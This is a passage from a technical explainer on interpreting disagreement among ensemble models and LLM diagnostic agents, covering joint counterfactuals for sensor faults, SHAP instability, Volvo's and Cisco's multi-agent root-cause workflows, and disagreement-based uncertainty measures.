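In a real system, small differences between the regression weights settle these ties. If C carries slightly more weight than the alternatives, the smallest change for virtual sensors A and B is at C, so a majority vote picks C even though that sensor is working properly. Those two counterfactuals also contradict each other, because one lowers C and the other raises it. The smallest change that silences all three virtual sensors raises A by about 6 metres and lowers B and C by about 4 metres each, so the largest change is at A, the faulty sensor.

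Artelt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network with 29 pressure sensors and 2 flow sensors. They ran 434 scenarios, each with one faulty pressure sensor, and took the sensor with the largest change as the suspect. The joint counterfactual identified the right sensor 97 percent of the time. Separate counterfactuals, combined by a vote, were right 0 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for random guessing. They nearly always pointed to the same wrong sensor, because the smallest change depended on quirks of the individual models rather than on the fault. An operator could easily have mistaken that agreement for confirmation.

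These scenarios contained no leaks, so they tested only whether the method could find a broken sensor. In the 2025 study described earlier, Artelt and colleagues added leaks and used joint counterfactuals to distinguish them from sensor faults. On a version of the same network, a decision tree using the counterfactuals recognised 91 percent of small leaks, compared with 32 percent for a tree using the raw prediction errors. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the figures were 99 and 90 percent. The team also computed a counterfactual that shows how the pattern would have to differ for the classifier to report a sensor fault instead of a leak. An operator could compare that alternative with the actual readings, but the team had not yet tested the explanations with operators.

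A single consistent explanation is better when members monitor different parts of one system and the same event has probably triggered them all. Otherwise, the operator could receive 29 accounts of one broken sensor. The town's three models, however, attribute the same fall in pressure to different causes. An explanation they share, such as that none of them might have flagged an anomaly if A had read 50 metres, doesn't help the operator tell whether the cause is a leak, a faulty sensor or a surge in demand. Showing the three rival explanations side by side is more useful.

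Sometimes no shared counterfactual exists. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) studies changes that would turn a refused loan into an approved one under several similarly accurate models. The required change may be more than the applicant can make, or there may be no application that every model would approve. In the paper's experiments, requiring approval from more diverse models could substantially lower the success rate. *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) relaxes the requirement by letting the user set the share of members that the counterfactual must satisfy. A water utility could use a similar setting, showing one explanation if only a small share of members may go unsatisfied and a separate one for any member that the shared counterfactual does not satisfy.

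### Variation from the method and variation between models

Two explanations can differ even when they come from the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, which differed only in SHAP's random sampling, ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest.

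An operator who sees two explanations therefore needs to know what varied between them:

| What changed | What stayed the same | What the difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The data and the task | Several hypotheses fit the data |
| The explanation method | The model and the case | The methods measure different things |
| The random sample | The model, the case and the method | The estimate is noisy |

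Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained models with the SHAP settings fixed and when they reran SHAP on fixed models. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on datasets of 392 and 988 records, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. In one of those larger datasets, two SHAP runs on the same neural network disagreed about the most important input in 43 percent of comparisons. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

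Replacing the background data with a few cluster centres made the runs much more repeatable, but often produced a different top three inputs than the full training data did. Levy and colleagues summarised their background data this way, so their SHAP profiles may partly reflect the summary. The choice of SHAP software also affects the rankings. In *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), two SHAP explainers applied to the same fraud-detection network produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.49.

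An engineer can test whether a difference in explanations corresponds to a difference in behaviour. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) examined pairs of similarly accurate models with different top-ranked inputs. They changed each of those inputs slightly and measured how much the predictions moved. If the explanations are right, each model should respond more strongly to its own top input than the other model does. With SHAP, 76 percent of these pairs failed the test on house prices and 66 percent failed on wine quality. Only 10 to 12 percent of all pairs had different top inputs, however, and all the house-price models came from one family. Models as different as the town's might do better, but the test is easy enough to run before showing an operator two attributions as competing explanations.

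### Agreement as a reliability check

Once an engineer has ruled out noise from the explanation method, disagreement between equally accurate models can be informative. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested whether this disagreement shows that a single model's explanation is unreliable. They simulated 81 datasets from known formulas so they could compare each explanation with the truth. For each dataset they collected ten models whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other, a small sample of the Rashomon set.

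The models often ranked the inputs differently. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input came first in one model and eleventh in another. Wang and colleagues defined agreement as the average correlation between the models' rankings, and then compared it with how well the explanations matched the truth:

| What the researchers compared across the SHAP models | Correlation with recovering the true ranking of inputs | Correlation with recovering the true direction of effects |
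|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Low agreement between explanations is a useful warning that a ranking of inputs may be wrong, but a much weaker guide to whether raising an input raises or lowers the true outcome. Agreement between predictions gave almost no information about the ranking, since models can reach the same answer by relying on different inputs.

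Wang and colleagues measured agreement over whole datasets, so their result does not show that the check can identify a bad explanation of one night's anomaly. High agreement does not guarantee a good explanation, because ten models trained on the same records can all rely on the same misleading input. A utility could use the check to decide whether to show operators its leak classifier's attributions at all.

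### When averaging explanations helps

To address variation among explanations, Wang and colleagues averaged them across the ten models for each dataset. Averaging modestly improved how well SHAP recovered the direction of effects, but serious errors remained on some datasets.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, studied averaging across methods instead. They applied ten attribution methods to an image classifier, each ranking small patches of an image by importance. They then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured how well the model still classified the images. A lower score is better, because hiding the patches that matter should make classification worse.

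| Explanation | ImageNet photographs | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all methods | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, selected methods | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that awards points by rank. Simple averaging did worse than the best single method on both datasets, while voting among selected methods did better. The voting rules assume that the explanations scatter around a true ranking $\pi^*$, with large errors much rarer than small ones:

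$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings and $\gamma$ controls the scatter. Xu and colleagues kept only a set of leading explanations whose distances fitted this pattern. A method that is consistently wrong violates the assumption and can worsen the combined ranking. Training the models on separate data, to make their explanations more independent, made no meaningful difference.

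On a second measure, however, based on changes in the model's predictions, the best single method beat the best selected combination on ImageNet, with a lower score (0.34 against 0.37). The selection step can also miss errors that methods share. Because the true ranking is unknown, the step uses distances from the combined ranking, and several methods with the same mistake would lie close to it.

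Averaging makes most sense for repeated or alternative explanations of one model, because attributions from members with different hypotheses can cancel out. If a low reading at A raises one model's leak probability by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the average attribution is zero, even though both models depend heavily on that reading.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by keeping only the statements about importance that hold in every good model. If the models all rank pressure above the hour but differ on the order of the hour and the inlet flow, the explanation ranks pressure above the hour and doesn't rank the hour against the inlet flow.

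### Why an attribution does not establish a cause

In the earlier example, the pressure reading at A contributed 0.45 to the hydraulic model's leak probability. This attribution shows how much the reading affected the model's output, but it can't distinguish a burst pipe from a drifting sensor, because the model receives the same number in both cases.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or a similar method, LIME, and found that 42.5 percent treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world. They recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

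Correlated inputs make the problem worse. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examines accurate detectors whose inputs depend on one another, and concludes that the attributions reflected how SHAP handles missing inputs more than how the malware behaved. Neighbouring pressure sensors are also strongly correlated. When SHAP combines tonight's reading at A with an old reading at B, it can create a pair of readings that the pipes could never produce, and the model's output for that pair affects the attribution.

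Rigorously locating the source of an anomaly requires a causal model of the system, as Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) note in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, show how to do this when the causal graph is known. Their method scores how surprising each variable's value is given its direct causes, then uses Shapley values to divide the anomaly among the variables that led to it. If the pumping station's pressure drops and sensor A's reading falls with it, the method attributes the anomaly to the station, because A's reading is unsurprising given the station's pressure.

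The calculation assumes that the graph still holds during the anomaly. In a water network, a burst main or a wrongly closed valve can change which points affect which, so the graph may be wrong when the operator needs it.

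## Language models that investigate the same incident separately

The members described so far output scores or labels, which other software must turn into explanations. A language model can write a hypothesis in words and cite the evidence for it. It can also work as an agent, calling tools such as a log search, reading the results and choosing its next step. In the town, an agent could read the pressure records and the maintenance log and report that a contractor had probably left a valve closed, a cause that none of the three existing models can output.

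Several agents that investigate the same incident form an ensemble. Failures in software and computer networks are convenient test cases for such an ensemble because the eventual repair usually shows the cause.

### Why a single agent keeps its first theory

An agent chooses each step based on the text accumulated so far, including its own earlier conclusions. If it decides early that the town has a leak, its next queries will probably concern leaks, and the results will add more text about leaks. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, warn that a wrong early choice can steer every later tool call and lead to a coherent but incorrect result. Asking the agent to review its answer afterwards may not correct the error. *DeepRewind* (2026) points out that such methods do not track which later claims depended on the early one.

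The first theory can also come from the person who reports the problem. One failure listed in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) is an agent accepting a user's imprecise description of a device instead of checking it with an available diagnostic tool.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, studied these failures in 48,000 simulated diagnoses of faults in two cloud systems. Six open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, received the alerts that each fault had triggered and had access to a map of the system's components. They had to name the three most likely causes. The best combination of model and method included the right component and type of fault among its three causes in 36 percent of cases on the easier system and 9 percent on the harder one.

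The team drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures and had another language model, GPT-5, look for them in 3,073 of the diagnoses. Two of them concern an agent that keeps its first theory. "Anchoring bias" is fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. "Failure to update belief" is keeping a claim after later evidence has contradicted it. For example, an agent blames a data store, a tool then shows the data store working normally, and the agent still blames it in its final answer.

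To measure how these failures relate to wrong diagnoses, Riddell and colleagues calculated a risk difference and a relative risk:

$$RD = p_1 - p_0 \qquad RR = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of correct diagnoses when the failure is present and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. For both failures, the risk difference was below −0.15 and the relative risk below 0.55. For instance, if agents without anchoring were right 40 percent of the time, agents with it would be right less than 22 percent of the time.

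This is an association, and a difficult incident could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. The models were also small or old by current standards. They received only alerts and system information, so the study covers early theories that the models formed themselves and doesn't measure how much a theory suggested by a person adds to the problem.

Running the same agent again may not reveal an agent's mistake. Mehta and Datta ran an agent ten times on each of 100 factual questions. On 21 of the 94 questions they could analyse, at least 60 percent of the runs gave the same answer, but at most 20 percent were right. The model's internal states were about as similar across runs on these questions as on the questions it usually got right.

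Asking one agent for several hypotheses has a different weakness. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often proposed a second and third hypothesis because the task required three, even when the evidence for them was weak.

### How Volvo separates its analysts

Volvo Autonomous Solutions operates driverless mining trucks. When one stops unexpectedly, engineers may have only a recording of several gigabytes and a short ticket that gives an approximate time and sometimes a suspected cause. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) first tried a single agent, but it tended to adopt the cause suggested in the ticket or stop at the first plausible explanation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes the workflow they built next, in which several language-model analysts investigate in separate sessions, so that none sees another's reasoning.

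The workflow first separates the ticket into a neutral incident record, which describes only the symptoms, and the reporter's theory, if there is one. In the town, the note "leak near A, pressure down since three" would become "pressure at A down since three", with "leak near A" stored separately. This step must preserve the facts behind the theory, because another analyst may need them to reach a different conclusion.

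Next, the workflow corrects the time of the incident. People often write tickets several minutes after a fault begins, so the software searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error. These two times mark the period to examine.

The workflow then prepares two evidence files for all the analysts: a snapshot of every subsystem at those two moments, and an event chain, which is a timeline of relevant messages, signals and changes of state. Statistical tests and fixed rules select most of the material, and a language model condenses it. In an earlier version, each analyst searched the recording separately, at a median cost of $21.09 per incident. Sharing the evidence helped reduce this to $8.69.

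The analysts are less independent because they all read the same event chain first. The extraction rules select departures from normal behaviour, so the chain can omit a cause that leaves no such trace, such as a message that never arrived. The analysts can still query the logs and the code themselves, but something has to prompt them to do so.

Each analyst applies a different method:

| Analyst | Method |
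|---|---|
| Structured | Builds a fault tree, which branches down from the symptom to the conditions that could have produced it |
| Creative | Repeatedly asks why something happened, and compares where and when the problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but did not |
| Code | Traces logged messages back through the program to the functions that produced them |
| Regression | Looks for a recent code change that could have introduced the fault, and abstains if it finds none |
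| Seed evaluator | Looks for evidence for and against the reporter's theory |

Only the seed evaluator sees the reporter's theory, and it runs only when the ticket contains one. The other four run on every incident.

Every hypothesis must contain a single claim that evidence could refute, the evidence for it, its predictions and the code it implicates. The analyst must also enter at least one piece of counter-evidence or state that it found none. Counter-evidence to the town's leak hypothesis might be that pressure at neighbouring sensors stayed normal.

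Finally, the workflow merges and ranks the hypotheses. Software flags hypotheses with similar wording, and a coordinating agent merges those that describe the same mechanism. A separate language model rates each merged hypothesis on five criteria, including how much it explains and whether it fits the recorded positions and times. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the number of analysts who proposed the hypothesis, so corroboration raises its rank. The analysts do not rate their own hypotheses, because language models' stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

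### Results on 12 truck incidents

Seegers and colleagues tested the workflow on 12 solved incidents, using the code as it stood just before each repair. They compared it with a single agent that had the same language model (Claude Sonnet 5), tools and background files. Each system submitted three ranked hypotheses, and the team checked whether these named the code that the engineers had changed.

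| Result | Workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module in the top three | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right file in the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function in the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Right file in the first hypothesis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The workflow located the code more precisely in four incidents and less precisely in two, with no difference in the other six. A gap this small could be due to chance. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same coding agent three times on 90 cloud incidents. The agent solved 62, 69 and 76 percent of them with one of the weaker models, but its results varied much less with a stronger model.

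The workflow also cost about eight and a half times as much as the single agent for a typical incident, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work. A fairer test would run the single agent repeatedly, at the same total cost, and merge the hypotheses in the same way.

Two Volvo engineers also rated the workflow's hypotheses against the known repair, because a hypothesis can name the right file and still explain the defect wrongly. A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 meant the hypothesis identified the defect. One engineer accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine incidents, but the other did so in only four, all among those nine. In three incidents, the workflow named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation.

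The experts did not rate the single agent's hypotheses, so the study cannot show that separate analysts explain failures better than a single agent does. The experts also knew the correct repair, which an engineer facing conflicting hypotheses during a live incident would not know.

In two incidents, neither expert accepted any explanation, but both thought the event chain narrowed the search to the right area. No rater judged any of the 12 chains misleading.

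Bi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about elaborate workflows in general. They compared simple setups, in which one language model directed its own investigation or reasoned freely over prepared evidence, with five published agent systems that prescribe more of the steps. Averaged over three models, the simple setups named the right cause first in 65 to 77 percent of incidents, and the published systems did so in 16 to 53 percent. In the weakest published system, several agents with different roles voted on the answer, although it completed only some of its runs.

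In one incident, a shopping-cart service could not connect to an inventory service. The voting system followed the calls each service received and stopped at the cart because the inventory service was no longer receiving any. An agent that could choose its own searches found the refused connections in the logs. Volvo's design was not among the five. Its analysts can make their own searches, but its shared event chain has a similar weakness when the important clue is an event that did not happen.

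### When corroboration hides the right answer

Investigating an incident several times often produces the right answer without showing which one it is. In the study by Bi and colleagues, two agents using the weaker model each found the right cause at least once in three runs for about 85 percent of incidents, but an average run was right only about 69 percent of the time. An ensemble could close part of that gap if it had a reliable way to choose among the answers.

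Volvo's workflow relies partly on corroboration, which worked well in one rollover test, case C07. A truck stopped because its trailer was tilted, but after a remote restart it finished dumping its load at the same angle. The reporter suspected the unloading place. Three analysts who had not seen that theory found that the restart had created a new safety check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out. The seed evaluator found the same mechanism while testing the reporter's theory. The merged hypothesis, which the workflow ranked first, matched the repaired function.

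In case C02, corroboration was less helpful. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp with a forbidden drop-off, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, and blamed missing hysteresis in the speed control. Hysteresis uses different thresholds for switching something on and off, which prevents rapid switching when a value hovers near a threshold. The repair added hysteresis, but to a different component, which searched for undriveable terrain only while the truck was below a certain speed. The brief speeding had switched off this search, so the edge went undetected.

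The single agent followed the reporter and treated the incident as a speed-control or braking problem in all three of its hypotheses. The workflow's neutral record included the excess speed but omitted the claim that speed control was to blame. The structured analyst traced the speed to the terrain search, which matched the repair, and both experts rated this hypothesis 4 or 5. But no other analyst had proposed it, so it received no credit for corroboration and the workflow ranked it third. An engineer shown only the top hypothesis would not have seen it.

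Case C09 shows why discarding the reporter's theory would also be wrong. Only the seed evaluator, working from that theory, produced a hypothesis that both experts rated 5, and the workflow ranked it second. The design puts such hypotheses at a disadvantage because it gives the theory to one analyst and then rewards hypotheses that several analysts propose. Even a correct theory receives only one vote unless another analyst reaches the same idea from the evidence alone.

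The team traced nine accepted hypotheses, one for each solved incident, to their analysts. Eight had at least two contributors. This does not show that corroboration identifies correct explanations, because many rejected hypotheses may also have had several contributors. The ranking that selected the three hypotheses the experts saw already favoured those with several contributors.

Across all 36 hypotheses, the workflow's ranking scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with the experts' average ratings. The scores are meant only to order hypotheses within one incident, so this correlation does not fully test the ranking. The more lenient expert accepted the top-ranked hypothesis in seven of nine incidents, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order. For the stricter expert, the ranking did no better than chance. Either way, engineers should not treat a high score as a high probability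 that a hypothesis is correct.

All the analysts also used the same base model. Different instructions may lead them to different evidence, but they can share gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning, and language models' errors are often correlated. Agreement among three analysts may therefore support an explanation much less than agreement among three independent investigators would.

### Stability within a model and agreement between models

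PROBE, a system built at Cisco to diagnose Wi-Fi faults, separates two kinds of agreement that Volvo's count of analysts does not distinguish. Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) describe it in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*. PROBE works from packet captures, which record the messages, called frames, that pass between a device and the network. It runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times with different instructions, asking for three candidate diagnoses each time, and gets a second opinion from a different model family, Llama 3.3 70B.

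Each candidate lists the key frames that support it and gives one of four verdicts: confirmed issue, plausible issue, insufficient evidence or no issue. The insufficient-evidence verdict matters because captures can end too soon. In one capture, a security exchange broke off after the second of its four messages. A human expert called the capture inconclusive, but Sonnet concluded that the network had rejected the device because of a wrong password.

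PROBE measures stability within the main model by comparing the best candidate from each run:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}S_{\text{frames}} + \tfrac{1}{2}S_{\text{verdict}}$$

$$S_{\text{frames}} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|K_i\cap K_j|}{|K_i\cup K_j|} \qquad S_{\text{verdict}} = \frac{\max_v |\{i: v_i=v\}|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $K_i$ is the set of key frames from run $i$, and $v_i$ is that run's verdict. $S_{\text{frames}}$ is the average overlap in key frames between pairs of runs, and $S_{\text{verdict}}$ is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

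Agreement between the two model families has its own formula:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[v_{\text{pri}}=v_{\text{sec}}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{|K_{\text{pri}}\cap K_{\text{sec}}|}{|K_{\text{pri}}\cup K_{\text{sec}}|}$$

"Pri" and "sec" refer to the candidates selected from the primary and second-opinion models. The first term is one half if their verdicts match and zero otherwise. The second term depends on how much their key frames overlap.

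A third measure, evidence validity $E$, multiplies the share of cited frames that exist in the capture by the share of evidence items that the candidate marks as supporting its verdict. PROBE combines all of these into a score:

$$C = 0.75\,(0.40E + 0.30S_{\text{frames}} + 0.30S_{\text{verdict}}) + 0.25A$$

Suppose the three Sonnet runs cite frames {82, 88}, {88} and {88}, and two of them confirm a fault. The pairwise frame overlaps are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so $S_{\text{frames}}$ is about 0.67. $S_{\text{verdict}}$ is also about 0.67 because two of the three verdicts agree. If PROBE selects the first run's candidate, and Llama also confirms a fault but cites only frame 88, then $A$ is 0.75. With fully valid evidence, $C$ is about 0.79, above the 0.70 threshold for accepting a diagnosis without human review. If Llama had given a different verdict and cited entirely different frames, $C$ would be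 0.60 and a person would review the case.

By these definitions, agreement among Volvo's analysts is evidence of stability within one model, but it cannot show whether a model from another family would reach the same conclusion.

The team tested PROBE on 87 captures, each containing a confirmed fault. Two experts had reviewed 17 of these, which gave 104 capture-reviewer pairs. The main measure was a weighted F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and reflects both how many of the right frames a diagnosis includes and how many wrong ones. Key frames counted five times as much as others.

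| Method | Weighted F1 | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| One Sonnet run | 0.912 | 21% |
| Majority vote among Sonnet runs | 0.842 | 50% |
| Majority vote, with Llama's second opinion available | 0.845 | 50% |
| One Sonnet run, checked against the capture | 0.964 | not measured |
| All candidates, checked against the capture | 0.957 | not measured |

Majority voting more than doubled the share of missed faults. When the evidence was subtle, the models tended to choose a cautious verdict such as "no issue", and these verdicts outvoted candidates that had found the fault. Henry and colleagues write that a minority candidate had identified the fault in every case missed by the vote. But they also describe captures on which all nine Sonnet candidates and Llama agreed on a wrong verdict, so the claim cannot be true of every case.

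In the last two rows, PROBE replaced voting with a reconciler, another language model (Claude Opus 4.1) that compares the candidates with the packets and can choose a diagnosis that appears in only one candidate. The reconciler recovered many minority diagnoses, but a single draft checked the same way scored slightly higher than the full ensemble. The experiment therefore supports checking hypotheses against the original evidence, but gives little reason to generate many of them.

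Even that result may be inflated, because Sonnet and Opus had helped to write the reference answers, using a process much like the one-draft method. The reconciler also received the human expert's notes. The test included no fault-free captures, so it could not measure false alarms, and a system that always reported a fault would have missed none.

The combined score $C$ did not predict which diagnoses were correct. Its ROC-AUC was 55 for the majority vote and 41 for the full system, where 50 is chance. The figure of 41 is uncertain because the full system made only four errors in 100 cases. For the majority vote, the score failed because high agreement was often agreement on a wrong verdict. The models' own confidence was no more useful, since 71 percent of the values they reported for their drafts were exactly 0.95.

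The acceptance threshold also failed in practice, because scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.625 and PROBE's rule would have sent every capture to a person. Henry and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to their instructions, which did not reliably lead the models to mark evidence as supporting a no-fault verdict. They suggest using the score to find difficult captures instead.

A utility that used language-model analysts could show its operator every hypothesis that passed a check against the sensor readings, including those proposed by only one analyst. It could also list which analysts and model families had proposed each hypothesis. The operator could then see that four analysts had suggested a leak and one a closed valve, and still send someone to check the valve first if that was quicker.

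## What disagreement among members does and does not signal

An operator with three hypotheses on the screen can see that the members disagree, but software that screens thousands of readings a night has to measure the disagreement and compare it with a threshold before it alerts anyone. Engineers commonly use the variance of the members' outputs, the split of their votes, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a quantity from information theory. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out that such measures depend only on the members' predictions, so a system can calculate them before anyone knows the right answer.

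### Measuring disagreement

Let $p_m(k)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to cause $k$, and $\bar p(k)$ the average over all $M$ members. The variance, summed over the $K$ causes, is

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(k)-\bar p(k)\big)^2$$

The vote split uses only each member's preferred cause. If $n_k$ of the $N$ members that voted prefer cause $k$, the share outside the largest group is

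$$W = 1 - \frac{\max_k n_k}{N}$$

Jensen–Shannon disagreement is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members:

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k)$$

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability across the possible causes. It is zero when one cause has all the probability and highest when every cause is equally likely. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

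Suppose three classifiers estimate the probability that the town has a leak, with "no leak" as the only alternative:

| Leak probabilities | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Disagreement $D$ | Variance $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 | 0.213 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The mean and its entropy are the same in both rows, but the disagreement differs. It is 0.46 nats for the town's original three models, which are each 80 percent sure of a different cause.

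The vote split is easier to explain to an operator but doesn't reflect how confident each member is. Leak probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 give one dissenting vote in three, and so do 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49. Jensen–Shannon disagreement is about 0.58 nats for the first group and 0.0002 for the second.

### Noise and missing knowledge

Researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as when a leak changes the pressure by less than the sensor's random error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A utility might resolve epistemic uncertainty with more training records, but not aleatoric uncertainty.

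Many researchers use the terms in the formula for $D$ to measure the two kinds. They treat the members' mean entropy as aleatoric and the disagreement as epistemic. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as pressure, the equivalent formula is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

where member $m$ predicts the value $\mu_m$ with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. The first term is the noise that the members expect, and the second is their disagreement.

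This reading fails when all the members lack the same information. Suppose a contractor's log would show that a valve is closed, but none of the three classifiers receives the log. All three might then give a leak a probability of 0.5. The formula would count their uncertainty as aleatoric, although the log would remove it. If all three instead gave a leak a probability of 0.99, both terms would be close to zero and the ensemble would still be wrong.

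Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate the error that disagreement can reveal from the error that it cannot:

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E)$$

$\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The difference $\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}$ is the improvement from combining the members, which exists only because they differ. The remaining excess loss, $L_{\text{ens}} - E$, includes the errors they share.

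As language models grow, the visible part of the avoidable error, which shows up as disagreement, shrinks more slowly than the invisible part. Across the public model families the team fitted, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part by roughly 24 to 37 percent and the invisible part by roughly 42 to 53 percent. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the avoidable error in larger models, though the exact share depends on an estimate of $E$. Models that shared more of their training before diverging disagreed less, so copies of one model with small late adjustments make a poor ensemble for this purpose.

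### Four causes behind the same number

The leak probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 could arise in at least four ways:

| Cause | What might have happened in the town | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous event | The fall in pressure fits both a small leak and a factory filling its tank, and the members draw the line between them in different places | A different kind of measurement |
| Unfamiliar input | The utility has rerouted a main, and no member has trained on readings from the new layout | Records from the new layout |
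| Weak member | One classifier trained on records with wrong time stamps | Repairing or removing that classifier |
| Training noise | The members started from different random weights, and another run would give a different spread | More runs |

The disagreement is 0.245 nats in every row, because the formula uses only the three outputs. To find the cause, an engineer needs other information, such as each member's past accuracy, how far the reading lies from the training data, and whether the disagreement persists after retraining.

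The causes can also occur together. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) discusses programs that outline the hippocampus on brain scans. A poor scan adds noise, which is aleatoric, but it can also differ from the scans each program was developed on. If it differs more for some programs than for others, they disagree more. The study concludes that entropy, variance and mutual information (another name for $D$) do not correspond neatly to either kind of uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar mixture in text. One family of language models disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical notation, than on web pages. In another family, hard-to-predict words and word fragments accounted for a growing share of the disagreement as the models grew.

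### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Of the four causes, unfamiliar input has received the most attention, because a system that could recognise it could flag when its predictions may be unreliable. The case for deep ensembles began with Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They recommended five members as a default and showed that the combined prediction was more uncertain on kinds of example absent from training.

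*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) then compared several methods on images, text and advertising data while making the inputs less and less like the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. But every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs moved further from the training data. Both studies mainly judged the uncertainty of the combined prediction, which includes each member's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement among members.

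In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) separated disagreement among members from the members' own uncertainty. Their image ensembles disagreed more on shifted data. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain on average, the difference in disagreement was at most a few percentage points, or not statistically significant, in every case they tested. Disagreement had risen because the individual members were more uncertain, and a single model's uncertainty can provide that warning. Abe and colleagues also found that a larger single network could match an ensemble's performance on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues found no such benefit when they doubled the width of their network, so the size and design of the single model probably matter.

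In some models, the members hardly disagree at all. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that pass information between connected points, such as neighbouring places on a road map. A utility might use this type of model to estimate pressure at junctions without sensors. On a task of filling in traffic speeds, the team scored each method by its negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors and is better when lower:

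| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Same prediction and uncertainty everywhere | 1.37 |
| One graph network | 2.51 |
| Five graph networks | 2.39 |
| Gaussian process on the road map | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant guess but scored much worse because its uncertainty was so low. The Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, did best. The team found little disagreement on all eight of its datasets. For two of them, it also tested shifted data. Errors grew, but the ensemble's advantage over a single network stayed just as small.

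Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement partly to smoothing. Graph networks tend to make similar predictions for neighbouring points, and all members must fit the same measured points, which leaves them little room to differ in between. If the members fit those points exactly, their total variance obeys

$$V_{\text{total}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

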